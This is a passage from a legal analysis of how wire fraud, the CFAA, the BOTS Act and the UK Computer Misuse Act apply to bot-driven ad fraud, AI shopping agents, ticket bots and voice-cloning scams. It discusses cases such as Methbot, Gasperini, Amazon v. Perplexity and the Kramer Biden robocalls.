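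The appeal court also let the cybersecurity companies' testimony stand, found that 27 months in jail before trial had not violated Zhukov's right to a speedy trial, and upheld an estimated loss of $7.6 million. Zhukov did not ask the judges to decide whether faking an ad view is wire fraud, so they didn't rule on it. Their order isn't binding in later cases anyway. The conviction shows that a jury will treat fake ad views as fraud, but it doesn't settle whether a lie told only to software can be material, which Smith's guilty plea also left open.

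The Supreme Court decided *Ciminelli* two weeks after the Zhukov order, but the decision would not have helped Zhukov or Smith, because both men obtained money by lying.

### 3ve and its infected computers

Ovsyannikov also led his own scheme, which the industry calls 3ve. His group likewise posed as an ad network and loaded ads on fake pages, but it used computers infected with malicious software, and at one point it had access to more than 1.7 million of them. A hidden browser opened the pages without the owner noticing. In May 2018, for instance, a computer at a business in Blue Point, New York, loaded an ad for a nonprofit hospital in a nearby town.

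Infected home computers are useful to a fraudster because they have genuine home IP addresses. Zhukov had to forge entries in a public register to get the same effect. Hacking improved the disguise, but it also gave prosecutors a second group of victims, the computers' owners, and several more offenses to charge.

The 2018 indictment had 13 counts, four concerning Methbot and nine concerning 3ve. The 3ve counts included the same fraud and money laundering offenses as the Methbot counts, plus conspiracy to hack and the CFAA offenses of obtaining information, computer fraud and damage. The use of an infected computer could itself be the thing of value required for the computer fraud count. The damage count alleged harm to ten or more computers within a year, a threshold that almost any botnet (a network of infected computers under one person's control) would meet.

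Prosecutors also charged aggravated identity theft, on the theory that the infected computers' IP addresses identified their owners. No jury has considered that theory in this case, because the two defendants whom the United States extradited, Ovsyannikov and Yevgeniy Timchenko, pleaded guilty in September 2019. Both admitted to wire fraud conspiracy and related charges, according to *Two Kazakh Cybercriminals Plead Guilty in Global Digital Advertising Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York.

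Some click fraud schemes use both rented and infected computers. Crowell's *Is This the "3ve" of the Digital Ad Fraud Age?* (2018) explains that 3ve also used datacenter bots and passed their traffic through infected home computers. A fraudster who does this can face hacking charges even if most of the bots run on rented servers.

### Gasperini

Gasperini, an IT professional in Rome, built a botnet from storage computers made by QNAP. His virus gave him a hidden account with full control of each machine, then closed the security hole it had entered through so that other hackers couldn't use it. One of his servers held records of more than 155,000 infected computers worldwide. He could order them to copy password files, attack websites, or pose as human visitors and click on banner ads.

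The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit summarized the evidence against Gasperini in *United States v. Gasperini* (2018). Gasperini had leased the servers that controlled the botnet, and his email account contained a test copy of the virus. Several websites in the click scheme were registered in his name, and an Italian advertising company had agreed to pay him for each ad viewed on them. His servers sent him emails reporting "clicks completed". After his arrest in the Netherlands, he deleted the contents of his Google account and told someone to throw out the hard drives in his home.

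The jury nevertheless acquitted him of all five felonies, including wire fraud, and convicted him of a misdemeanor, a less serious offense under section 1030(a)(2) of the CFAA. The three cases compare as follows:

| | Methbot (Zhukov) | 3ve | Gasperini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | More than 2,000 rented servers | About 1.7 million infected computers | More than 155,000 infected storage computers |
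| Charges | 4 counts: wire fraud, money laundering and a conspiracy for each | 9 counts: fraud, money laundering, hacking and aggravated identity theft | 5 counts: two of hacking, wire fraud, and conspiracies to commit wire fraud and money laundering |
| Main evidence | Code and messages about faking users; matching IP addresses; Google's payment data | Spreadsheet of the servers; a list titled "New companies for spoofing"; messages | Leased control servers; test copy of the virus; advertising contract; emails counting clicks |
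| Outcome | Convicted by a jury on all counts, 2021 | Two guilty pleas, 2019; a third defendant still at large in 2022 | Acquitted of all felonies, convicted of one misdemeanor, 2017 |
| Sums | Victims paid over $7 million; $3.8 million forfeited | Victims paid over $29 million; $15.1 million recovered from Switzerland | No loss figure in either appeal ruling; $100,000 fine |
| Sentence | 10 years | Two defendants sentenced; prosecutors' 2022 announcement gives no terms | 1 year, the maximum |

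### Did the law fail, or the proof?

The Gasperini verdict is weak evidence that old statutes don't suit click fraud, because the jury had an applicable wire fraud charge in front of it. The trial judge, Nicholas Garaufis, had already rejected a claim that the statute didn't reach a scheme run from Italy. Although the jury acquitted Gasperini of the felonies, Garaufis found at sentencing that he had committed them. The judge needed only to find this more likely than not, while the jury had to be sure beyond a reasonable doubt. His finding would make no sense if the statutes didn't cover click fraud. Four years later, prosecutors from the same office used the same wire fraud statute to convict Zhukov.

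So the prosecution probably failed for lack of proof, although jurors don't give reasons for their verdicts. Gasperini's lawyer, Simone Bertollini, told them that no expert witness had seen the botnet and that the circumstantial evidence didn't lead back to his client. He also asked how there could be a conspiracy when prosecutors had charged nobody else. The defense's account appears in *Italian man extradited to Brooklyn acquitted of felony cyber crime charges* (PRWeb, 2017), a press release that calls the case the first click fraud trial in the United States.

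To convict Gasperini of the misdemeanor, the jurors had to accept that he had broken into the computers and taken information, so they can't have believed that investigators had the wrong man. The missing co-conspirators could explain the acquittals on conspiracy but not on wire fraud, which one person can commit alone. The failed charges all involved a dishonest plan to make money. Most likely, the jurors were convinced by the evidence of hacking but unsure about the evidence linking it to payments for clicks. They may also have compromised after two days of deliberation.

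The misdemeanor required much less proof. In a separate order, *United States v. Gasperini* (2018), the appeal judges noted that the offense "requires no fraud victim, foreign or domestic". The jury had ample evidence that Gasperini had entered nearly 2,000 computers in the United States without permission. If he had rented his computers, as Zhukov did, the jury probably could not have convicted him of anything. Prosecutors have no such fallback against someone who runs an AI-scaled scheme on ordinary cloud accounts, so they need strong evidence of the lie and the money.

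The fallback misdemeanor carried a maximum sentence of 12 months, while the sentencing guidelines range, counting the felonies, was 63 to 78 months. Gasperini had already spent 13 months in custody.

### Ad fraud in 2025 and 2026

Companies that sell protection against ad fraud now blame AI for much of it. ADEX found that AI was involved in 52% of the ad fraud schemes it detected, according to Sultan (2026), in *ADEX*. The figure covers only ADEX's own cases, and "involved" could mean anything from an AI-written ad to a bot that imitates people. Spider Labs' *Spider AF Report Reveals $25.3B Global First Half Ad Fraud Losses* (2026) puts the fraudulent share of ad traffic at 5.58%.

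It's hard to know how reliable the $25.3 billion figure is. In 2018 Crowell cited expert estimates for the previous year that ranged from $6.5 billion to $65 billion, a range so wide that they are closer to guesses than measurements. The court in Zhukov's case had to tie its $7.6 million figure to particular IP addresses, and even that was an estimate.

A newer kind of scheme uses AI to attract real people. W&V's *KI-Slop wird zur Falle für digitale Mediabudgets* (2026) describes a network that the ad measurement company DoubleVerify named DreamScheme. Ads with AI-generated pictures of women promise phone users that they can create a virtual dream girlfriend. Users who click land on pages that exist mainly to show more ads.

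DreamScheme would be much harder to prosecute than Methbot. Its visitors are human, so the central lie in Zhukov's case is missing. The users are misled but lose time rather than money, while the advertisers pay for views that may have come from real people. Prosecutors would have to find a separate lie to the advertisers, perhaps about how the sites get their visitors. Otherwise they would have to rely on the disputed theory that deceiving one person to get another person's money is enough for fraud.

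Botnets are still in use too. *Google Breaks Up Ad Fraud Botnet Hitting Small Businesses* (Corbeels, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Google disrupted a botnet of about 2 million devices that had drained small businesses' advertising budgets with fake clicks. *Google bans Videostrong over backdoor it built into 1.3 million TV boxes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a manufacturer that built secret access into its boxes and ad fraud groups that paid to use it. Those groups could say that they rented the machines, like Zhukov, but the boxes' buyers presumably never agreed to it. Whether the manufacturer's permission would count depends on what "authorization" means in the CFAA.

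No public criminal charges appear to have followed any of these 2026 discoveries, and the visible action has come from companies. Google banned Videostrong and said that taking down the associated domains would cut off 10 million more devices. In July 2025 it had sued 25 unnamed people in China over BadBox 2.0, another botnet that included TV boxes. It sued partly under the CFAA, which also lets victims bring civil claims. MediaPost's *AI Driving Rising Levels Of Manipulative Ad Fraud* (2026) reports that advertising executives have asked Apple, Google and Microsoft to police their app stores better.

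So far, the lack of charges is weak evidence about what the law covers, because these investigations are slow. AdExchanger's *Why the DOJ Finally Cracked Down on Ad Fraud* reports that White Ops' paper on Methbot persuaded federal investigators that they had enough data to start tracking other ad fraud operations. White Ops published the paper in December 2016, and prosecutors announced the Methbot and 3ve charges 23 months later. At that pace, charges over the schemes exposed in 2026 would not appear until 2028.

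## Deciding whether a bot or AI agent had permission to use a computer

Gasperini broke into other people's computers and Zhukov rented his own, so neither case left much doubt about permission. Permission is less clear for most bots and AI agents, which visit public pages or use accounts that a site let someone open, but in ways the site forbids. If that counts as hacking, prosecutors have a charge that doesn't require proving a lie. It would also bring many more schemes within Executive Order 14409, which gives priority only to AI crimes that involve illegal access.

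### Van Buren and the closed gate

The CFAA covers two kinds of intruder. An outsider with no right to use a computer enters it "without authorization". An insider "exceeds authorized access" by using their permitted access to a computer to get information they are "not entitled so to obtain". For years, federal appeals courts disagreed over whether an insider breaks the law by looking up permitted information for a forbidden reason.

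In June 2021, the Supreme Court decided whether someone with valid access to a computer breaks the law by using it for a forbidden purpose. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had a login to a law enforcement database that he was supposed to use only for police work, and he searched it for license plate information for money. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains that the case depended on the word "so" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's phrase "not entitled so to obtain". Van Buren argued that "so" refers to the method, so if he was entitled to get the record by computer, his reasons didn't matter. The government argued that "so" also covers the circumstances, including the department's rule about purpose. Six justices sided with Van Buren, objecting that under the government's reading, limits on access could come from anywhere, even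 a private agreement.

The majority called the test a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a person either can or can't enter a computer system, or a particular part of it. Someone who may open one folder commits no offense by opening it for a bad reason, but does commit one by getting into another folder that is closed to them. Justice Thomas, dissenting, compared the case to trespass on land, where a person allowed to enter for one purpose can trespass by entering for another.

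In a footnote, the Court declined to decide whether only technology can put part of a computer off limits, or whether a contract or policy can too. The Congressional Research Service illustrates the problem with an employee who plays solitaire at work. If the employer's policy says that computers are for business use, the employee commits no federal crime by playing. If the policy bans everyone from opening the games folder, the footnote leaves room to argue that the policy alone put the folder off limits. Other parts of the opinion suggest that a policy is not enough, because they describe the offense as trespassing into computers.

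### Public pages

In the next major case, hiQ Labs used bots to collect information from public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers analyses of their staff. LinkedIn told hiQ to stop, and hiQ sued to keep its access. hiQ won an early ruling from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, but the Supreme Court told that court to reconsider the case after *Van Buren*.

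In *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp* (2022), the Ninth Circuit divided computers into three groups: those open to the public, those that require permission the user has, and those that require permission the user lacks. A public web page belongs to the first group, so it has "no gates to lift or lower in the first place". The judges reasoned that when everyone else may enter freely, shutting out one visitor is a ban rather than a lack of authorization. Site owners usually close a public page by requiring a password.

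Proskauer's *Taking Cue from the Supreme Court's Van Buren Decision* recounts that hiQ carried on after LinkedIn explicitly withdrew its permission. So a letter demanding that a bot stay away from a public page probably doesn't make its next visit a crime, at least in the western states. Courts elsewhere don't have to follow *hiQ*, which was only a ruling on a temporary order. The judges found that hiQ had raised serious questions about LinkedIn's use of the CFAA, but they didn't make a final decision in its favor.

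hiQ went on to lose. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping data and using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

### Why a broken rule is a weak basis for a charge

Terms of service mostly limit the purpose and manner of use, for example by restricting an account to personal use or banning automated tools. After *Van Buren*, a limit on purpose can't support a CFAA charge. A limit on manner looks very similar, because a member who uses a bot still gets only the information members may see. A prosecutor would have to show that a term closed off part of the site entirely, and then persuade a court to resolve the question *Van Buren* left open in its footnote in the government's favor.

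Courts also apply the rule of lenity, resolving real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy against bringing CFAA charges based only on a breach of a website's terms. A later administration could drop that policy, but it could not overturn the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren*.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

AI agents complicate the question because an agent can use a customer's account with the customer's permission while the website objects. In 2025 the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. If a user asks it to find a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. It is the browser on the user's computer that communicates with Amazon, through the user's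 password-protected account.

Before Perplexity released the Assistant, Amazon told its chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store, and repeated this afterwards. Browsers normally send websites a label, called a user-agent string, that describes the visiting software. Perplexity chose not to use one that would have identified the Assistant and made it easy to block. In November 2025 Amazon sued under California's computer crime law and the CFAA offense of obtaining information. It was a civil case, but courts read the CFAA the same way in civil and criminal cases, so a ruling for Amazon would have given prosecutors a new legal theory.

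Judge Maxine Chesney said at a hearing that the question was close. On March 9, 2026, she ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon customers' accounts while the case continued, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). She found strong evidence that the Assistant entered the accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", and that private account information went to Perplexity's servers. Amazon had also spent well over the $5,000 minimum for a civil claim, partly on employees' time building tools to block Comet.

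Her view that the customer's permission isn't enough had good support. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit considered a company that sent messages through Facebook with its users' consent. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarizes the resulting rule that a platform can withdraw a third party's access even if users willingly shared their passwords, and that continuing after a cease-and-desist letter is unauthorized access.

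Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the appeal court paused Chesney's order before it took effect. The court threw the order out on August 4. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), the Ninth Circuit decided that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, so it did not reach the question of permission. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The Assistant is a tool, and on the evidence before the court, the customer was the one using it to enter Amazon's store. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not amount to entry by Perplexity.

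Amazon had argued that the Assistant acts on its own, under the direction of Perplexity's servers, so its actions should count as Perplexity's. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. The judges admitted that neither comparison to older technology fits very well. In *Power Ventures*, the court had assumed without discussion that the company was accessing Facebook. The judges worried that Amazon's argument might turn ordinary shoppers into criminals, as accomplices to Perplexity's unauthorized access.

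Kieran McCarthy, a guest writer on a law blog, had called Chesney's ruling "a shockingly poor effort", and in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) he thinks the appeal court agreed with him. His criticism is too harsh, because the court faulted her on a point that it had skipped over in its own precedent.

On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to Yona, a legal writer at FindLaw. A software industry group supported the request, complaining of "profound uncertainty" about when a company is responsible for its agent's actions, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court denied the request on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

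The lawsuit continues because the ruling concerned only the temporary order. On September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it accuses Perplexity of telling the appeal court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a lot if it concerns which computers contact Amazon, because the August ruling depends on how Comet is built. Amazon now relies more on contract law, which the appeal judges expressly left available to it.

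Amazon had also started blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, with a popup telling shoppers that an "unauthorized AI agent" breaches Amazon's terms. If Muse browses from Meta's own computers, the reasoning that protected Perplexity might not apply to Meta.

The most useful part of the ruling for judging AI-scaled schemes is its finding that the Assistant is a tool. This finding protects the developer because it treats the customer as the one who enters the site. By the same reasoning, a criminal who directs an agent to enter other people's accounts is the one who enters them, and can't shift responsibility to the software.

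### Four examples

Suppose that a person runs software on a hotel-booking site.

Under *hiQ*, a bot that copies room prices from a site's public pages doesn't break the CFAA's access rules, even after the site has asked the bot's owner to stop. The owner could still be liable for breach of contract if they agreed to the site's terms. Flooding the site with requests to knock it offline could violate the CFAA's damage offense, which concerns harm to a computer rather than entry into it.

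The second bot logs in to an account that its owner opened and collects prices that only members can see. These pages are behind a password, so the bot needs permission, but its owner has it. The site bans bots, but after *Van Buren* that ban is a weak basis for a charge because it only limits how members use pages that are otherwise open to them. If the bot got into another customer's bookings, which the owner has no permission to see, an owner who intended that would have exceeded authorized access. The answer is less certain if the owner signed up under an invented name, since the site's operator could argue that it never gave the real person permission. Prosecutors in Smith's case avoided that problem by charging fraud.

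The third example is an agent that books rooms through its owner's account after the site has told it to stop. The result depends on who got the message and whose computer makes the visit. If the agent works through the owner's browser, the owner is the visitor, as in the Perplexity case, and still has a valid account. A message saying "no agents" looks like another limit on how the owner may use the site. If the site closes the account and the owner gets back in by some trick, the gate is down and the case for a CFAA charge is much stronger. If the agent runs on its developer's servers and the developer ignores a letter telling it to stay out, the developer is probably still liable under *Power Ventures*. That decision predates *Van Buren*, but the Ninth Circuit distinguished it in August without overruling it.

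In the last example, an agent finds and uses a stolen password, which is unauthorized access under every version of the test. Even a password holder who willingly shares a login may be unable to authorize its use. In *United States v. Nosal* (2016), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a former employee whose associates used a current employee's login after the company had cut off their own access. If the agent's owner told it to use the stolen password, the owner has committed the offense, and the charge is more serious if the aim was to defraud someone. If the agent used the password without being told to, the access was still unauthorized, but the CFAA also requires that a person intended it.

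Using the infected computers in 3ve resembles using the stolen password, because the computers' owners never gave permission. The TV boxes with a built-in backdoor are probably similar. A manufacturer no longer owns a box it has sold, so its permission shouldn't count for much.

### Ticket bots

In 2010, federal prosecutors in New Jersey tested hacking law on bots in an early case against ticket resellers. They charged Kenneth Lowson and three other men connected with Wiseguy Tickets with wire fraud and CFAA offenses. The company's software solved the puzzles that ticket sites use to keep bots out, posed as thousands of separate buyers, and bought more than a million tickets for concerts and sports events. Prosecutors put the profits at more than $25 million.

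The defense argued that the men had paid full price for every ticket and had violated only the sites' terms. The trial judge refused to dismiss the case, and Lowson pleaded guilty to conspiracy and received probation. No appeals court considered the prosecution's theory.

If the same prosecution were brought now, the hacking charges would be harder to sustain, because the ticket pages were open to the public and the puzzle checked whether a visitor was human, not whether they had permission. A court could still decide that the puzzle restricted access. The fraud charges would be stronger. Since *Kousisis*, it doesn't matter much that the sellers were paid, as long as the lies about who was buying were material.

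Congress wrote a separate rule for online ticket sales, the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016. The Act makes it illegal to get around a security measure or other technical control that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or keep its queue in order. It also forbids selling tickets obtained that way if the person selling them took part in the evasion, or knew or should have known about it. The law applies to public events at venues that hold more than 200 people.

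The BOTS Act avoids most of the difficulties in the Wiseguys case because a violation doesn't depend on whether the buyer had permission to use the website, told a lie, or cost anyone money. Despite the law's name, its ban doesn't mention bots, so a person who evades ticket limits by hand with hundreds of accounts can break it. An AI agent that buys two tickets for its owner within the limit doesn't violate the act. The act doesn't cover other goods, music streams, or advertisements. Bills to extend the idea to toys and other retail products, called the Stopping Grinch Bots Act, date back to 2018.

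The law carries only civil penalties, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and state attorneys general enforce it. Enforcement has been sparse. The FTC brought its first cases in January 2021, more than four years after the law passed, against three New York ticket brokers. They agreed to judgments of about $31 million but had to pay only $3.7 million because they couldn't afford the rest.

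Enforcement of the BOTS Act picked up after President Trump told the FTC in March 2025 to enforce it rigorously. That August the agency sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker, alleging that it used thousands of Ticketmaster accounts to buy at least 379,776 tickets in a little over a year. In September it sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, alleging among other things that they knowingly let brokers evade ticket limits. The BOTS Act can apply to a website that tolerates people fooling its own system if the website also profits from reselling the tickets, while a general fraud statute would be hard to apply in that situation.

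### The UK's Computer Misuse Act

The UK's hacking law is in some ways broader than the American one. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offense by causing a computer to do something in order to get access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorized and the person knows it. The maximum sentence is two years. Access is unauthorized if the person lacks consent to access "of the kind in question" from someone entitled to control such access.

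The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, interpreted those words in 1999. An American Express employee in Florida was allowed to open the customer accounts assigned to her, but she looked at others and passed the details to a man who used them for fraud. The Lords held that her permission to see some accounts did not extend to the rest, even though they contained the same sort of data. Courts have since convicted British police officers under section 1 for looking up records without a policing reason, which is essentially what Van Buren did.

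British judges have also limited the permission implied by public access. In 2006 the High Court considered a teenager who had used a program to send his former employer around five million emails. Anyone could write to the company's address, but the court held that the company's implied consent did not cover a flood of messages meant to disrupt its system. The teenager was charged with impairing a computer rather than gaining access to one, so the case isn't a direct answer to *hiQ*.

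These rulings give a British prosecutor more scope to bring a case in the third example, where the agent's owner was told to stop. An agent's access could be a different "kind" of access from a customer's own visit, and the message telling the owner to stop would help prove that the owner knew the access was unauthorized. An owner who honestly believed that the site allowed agents would lack the required knowledge.

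Most of the pressure for reform concerns people the act covers by accident. Security researchers who probe a system without permission commit an offense even if they only want to report its flaws, because the act has no public interest defense. The government began a review in 2021 and consulted in 2023, mainly on new police powers. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said ministers were working on a defense for researchers who find and report weaknesses responsibly. That would protect some well-meaning people, but it would not change the wording on consent or resolve the doubt about AI agents.

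## Charging scams and deceptions that use cloned voices

A scammer with a cloned voice rarely needs access to anyone's computer. The victim hears what sounds like someone they know asking for money and sends it, so prosecutors have little use for hacking law and have to charge the deception as fraud.

Voice cloning software learns how someone sounds from a recording, sometimes only seconds long, and then speaks any text in that voice. Some programs convert a caller's speech as they talk. Cloning is quick and cheap. According to the Federal Communications Commission's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), a New Orleans street magician received a script by email on the morning of January 20, 2024, and a little over an hour later sent back two recordings that sounded like President Biden. He got $150. The Commission, which regulates US telephone service, fined his client, Steve Kramer. Kramer was much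 harder to prosecute than callers who are after money, because he wasn't trying to get any from the people he called.

### Impersonating executives

In November 2026 federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit, whom they accuse of taking about $129 million from companies by imitating chief executives and lawyers. As ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) describes the alleged scheme, an accounting employee would get an email that seemed to come from the company's chief executive, asking for help with a confidential deal. The group then used AI to copy the executive's voice, and sometimes face, in a phone or video call. The fake executive referred the employee to a supposed lawyer at a major firm, who gave instructions for wiring money abroad. The group allegedly targeted thousands of companies,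 and its victims included hospital systems in Missouri and California, a Rhode Island bank and a Florida pet food company.

Wire fraud fits these facts easily. The callers lied about who was asking for the money, and that lie is material under any test because an accountant who would send millions to the boss would not send them to a stranger. The group wanted money, which is property, and it used emails and calls across borders. How the callers produced the voice is not an element of the offense. Prosecutors say Soall mainly played British lawyers and had a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". If he used his own voice, those calls support a conviction just as well as the ones that used AI.

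This also makes the fraud easier to prove. Prosecutors can show that a call was fake by having the real chief executive testify that they never made it. They need a forensic expert only if they want to show that software produced the voice. Because an employee heard the lie and acted on it, the defense can't argue that the scheme fooled only a machine, as Smith's lawyers might have.

Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) lists seven counts against each man: one of wire fraud, one of conspiracy to commit it, two of aggravated identity theft and three of money laundering. The core charges, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft, are the pair that Eichner, a lawyer who has worked as a federal prosecutor, recommended in the 2024 law review article *Artificial Intelligence and Weaponized Illusions*. Eichner also argued that lawmakers "do not need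 to create new laws" against criminal deepfakes (realistic AI imitations of real people).

No court has yet tested the New York charges. The Justice Department's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) reports two arrests in Spain and one in the United Kingdom between June and September, with extradition requests pending. As in Smith's case, the department calls the technology "super intelligence".

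### Is a voice a means of identification?

Aggravated identity theft adds two years to a fraud sentence, so prosecutors have a reason to charge it alongside wire fraud. Section 1028(d)(7) lists both a name and a "voice print" as means of identification, but a cloned voice may not count as a voice print.

When Congress added the term "voice print" in 1998, it usually meant a set of measurements that a security system could use to recognize a speaker. If a scammer uses a cloned voice to get past a bank's voice recognition system and into an account, prosecutors have a strong argument that the clone worked as a copy of the customer's voice print. The argument is weaker when a clone fools a relative by ear, because the relative notices only a resemblance. A gifted mimic could produce the same resemblance, and few people would say that a mimic uses someone's voice print. Prosecutors could reply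 that software, unlike a mimic, builds the imitation from measurements of the real person's speech. No appeals court appears to have settled the question, and the rule of lenity would help the defendant.

Prosecutors can usually avoid this problem by relying on the name, since a caller who claims to be a particular chief executive uses that person's name as well as their voice. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that the defendant must know the identification belongs to a real person, but someone who has cloned a real person's voice can hardly deny knowing that. Smith's account holders were invented, so their names could not support the charge.

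Whether a cloned voice counts as a voice print could decide a case in which the caller never gives a name. In some scams aimed at grandparents, the caller sobs "It's me" and waits for the victim to guess which grandchild is on the line. If the caller never adopts the guessed name, the voice may be the only identification used.

A second question is whether the stolen identity was central to the crime. *Dubin v. United States* (2023) involved David Dubin, who helped run a Texas psychology practice. The practice overcharged Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, by overstating the qualifications of the employee who had tested a patient. Because the bill included the patient's Medicaid number, prosecutors added a charge of aggravated identity theft. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Dubin on that charge. The majority held that the misuse of someone's identity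 must be at the "crux" of what makes the conduct criminal, which in a fraud case generally means deceiving someone about who is involved. Dubin lied about the service but did not mislead anyone about who the patient was.

Impersonating a chief executive passes this test easily, because the deception is about who is calling. *Dubin* would be more of an obstacle if a company cloned an actor's voice to narrate a false advertisement for a diet pill. The false claims about the pill would make the advertisement fraudulent, and the choice of narrator may be incidental. If the company wanted listeners to think the actor endorsed the pill, the voice would be part of the deception, and the charge would probably survive.

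### Cases where the evidence of AI is weaker

News reports of cloned-voice fraud far outnumber prosecutions, and the evidence that callers used AI varies a lot.

Eichner describes two early cases. In 2019 the head of a British energy company paid €220,000 to a Hungarian account after a call from someone he took for his boss at the German parent company, whose slight accent and "the melody of his voice" he recognized. He refused a second payment after a call from an unfamiliar Austrian number. In 2020 a branch manager in Hong Kong took a caller for the director of his Japanese parent company and began making transfers meant to total $35 million. Investigators in the United Arab Emirates traced about $400,000 to two US bank accounts and counted at least 17 people in the scheme, some of them unidentified. Eichner treats both as AI frauds, which is probably right, but no court seems to have examined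 the evidence, and a good mimic could have made either call.

The best-known case is the fraud on Arup, a British engineering firm. In January 2024 an employee in its Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the company's UK-based finance chief. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the finance chief and other colleagues. After the call the employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, about $25 million, to five Hong Kong bank accounts. Police concluded that everyone else on the call was fake. They believed the fraudsters had downloaded videos of the real people and added AI-generated voices.

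Hong Kong police classified the case as obtaining property by deception, an offense much older than deepfakes. They had not found the callers or made any arrests when they revealed the fraud in February 2024, and no prosecution appears to have followed.

That October the same police force arrested 27 people for conspiracy to defraud and other offenses over a romance scam. Police said the group used deepfakes to appear as attractive women on video calls and took about $46 million. American prosecutors could charge a scheme like this as wire fraud too, but probably not as identity theft if the women were invented.

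In March 2025 federal prosecutors in Vermont unsealed wire fraud charges against 25 Canadians accused of taking $21 million from hundreds of older Americans. Callers in the Montreal area allegedly pretended to be grandchildren who urgently needed bail money. The AI Incident Database's *$21M stolen from hundreds of U.S. retirees in 'grandparent scam,' prosecutors say* (2025) lists the case under a title in which the ring "allegedly used AI voice cloning", but the charges don't depend on cloning. This kind of scam worked long before voice cloning existed, because people can mistake a crying caller on a bad line for their grandchild.

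| Case | Money involved | Evidence of AI | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British energy company, 2019 | €220,000 | The victim's memory of the voice and the insurer's account | No known prosecution |
| Japanese company's Hong Kong branch, 2020 | $35 million | Emirati investigators' account | At least 17 suspects, no known trial |
| Arup, 2024 | About $25 million | Police conclusions about the video call | No known prosecution |
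| Montreal grandparent scam, charged 2025 | $21 million | Suspicion only | Wire fraud charges against 25 people |
| Soall, Hazan and Sheetrit, charged 2026 | About $129 million | Allegations in an indictment | Three arrests, extradition pending |

### The fake Biden calls

Kramer, a political consultant, had worked for Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the 2024 Democratic presidential nomination. The Phillips campaign denied involvement in the calls.

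Kramer wrote the script and included one of Biden's favorite phrases, "What a bunch of malarkey". The fake Biden told New Hampshire voters to "save your vote for the November election" and said that voting in the primary would only help Republicans. To make the calls more convincing, Kramer had them display the phone number of a former state Democratic Party chair who was leading a write-in effort for Biden. He told investigators that this was "a deliberate move by me". On the evening of January 21, 2024, two days before the primary, a calling company placed 9,581 calls for him.

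State prosecutors charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, each carrying up to one year. He admitted arranging the calls but testified that he wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI, describing the plan as "my one good deed this year". According to *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025), his lawyers argued that the voter suppression law did not cover the primary. They called it a meaningless straw poll because the Democratic National Committee had moved New Hampshire out of its traditional early place in the calendar and had not approved the January vote. They also argued that he hadn't impersonated a candidate, because the message never gave Biden's name and Biden had not put himself on the ballot.

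On June 13, 2025, a jury in Belknap County acquitted Kramer on all 22 counts. Nobody can be sure which argument persuaded the jurors. The two legal arguments would usually fail in other cases, because in most primaries the party recognizes the vote and the candidate is on the ballot.

The claim that he was issuing a warning is less convincing. He did not explain himself publicly until late February, days after the magician told NBC News who had hired him. Someone who wanted to prove a point about AI could have revealed the trick before the polls opened. He could also have sincerely wished to warn the country and still meant to keep voters at home, though that wish may have made jurors more sympathetic.

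None of these arguments depended on the voice being artificial, so Kramer's lawyers could have made nearly the same case if he had hired an impressionist.

### Did any law cover what Kramer did?

The wire fraud statute did not cover Kramer's calls because a vote is not money or property, and he was not trying to get either from the people he called. Other federal laws don't require a financial motive, so this alone doesn't prove a gap in coverage.

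The FCC fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids displaying false caller information "with the intent to defraud, cause harm, or wrongfully obtain anything of value". Intent to cause harm is enough, and the FCC found that Kramer meant to deprive people of their votes. The violation was displaying a false phone number, and the cloned voice was only further evidence of intent. Congress also made willful violations a crime, so federal prosecutors could have considered a misdemeanor charge.

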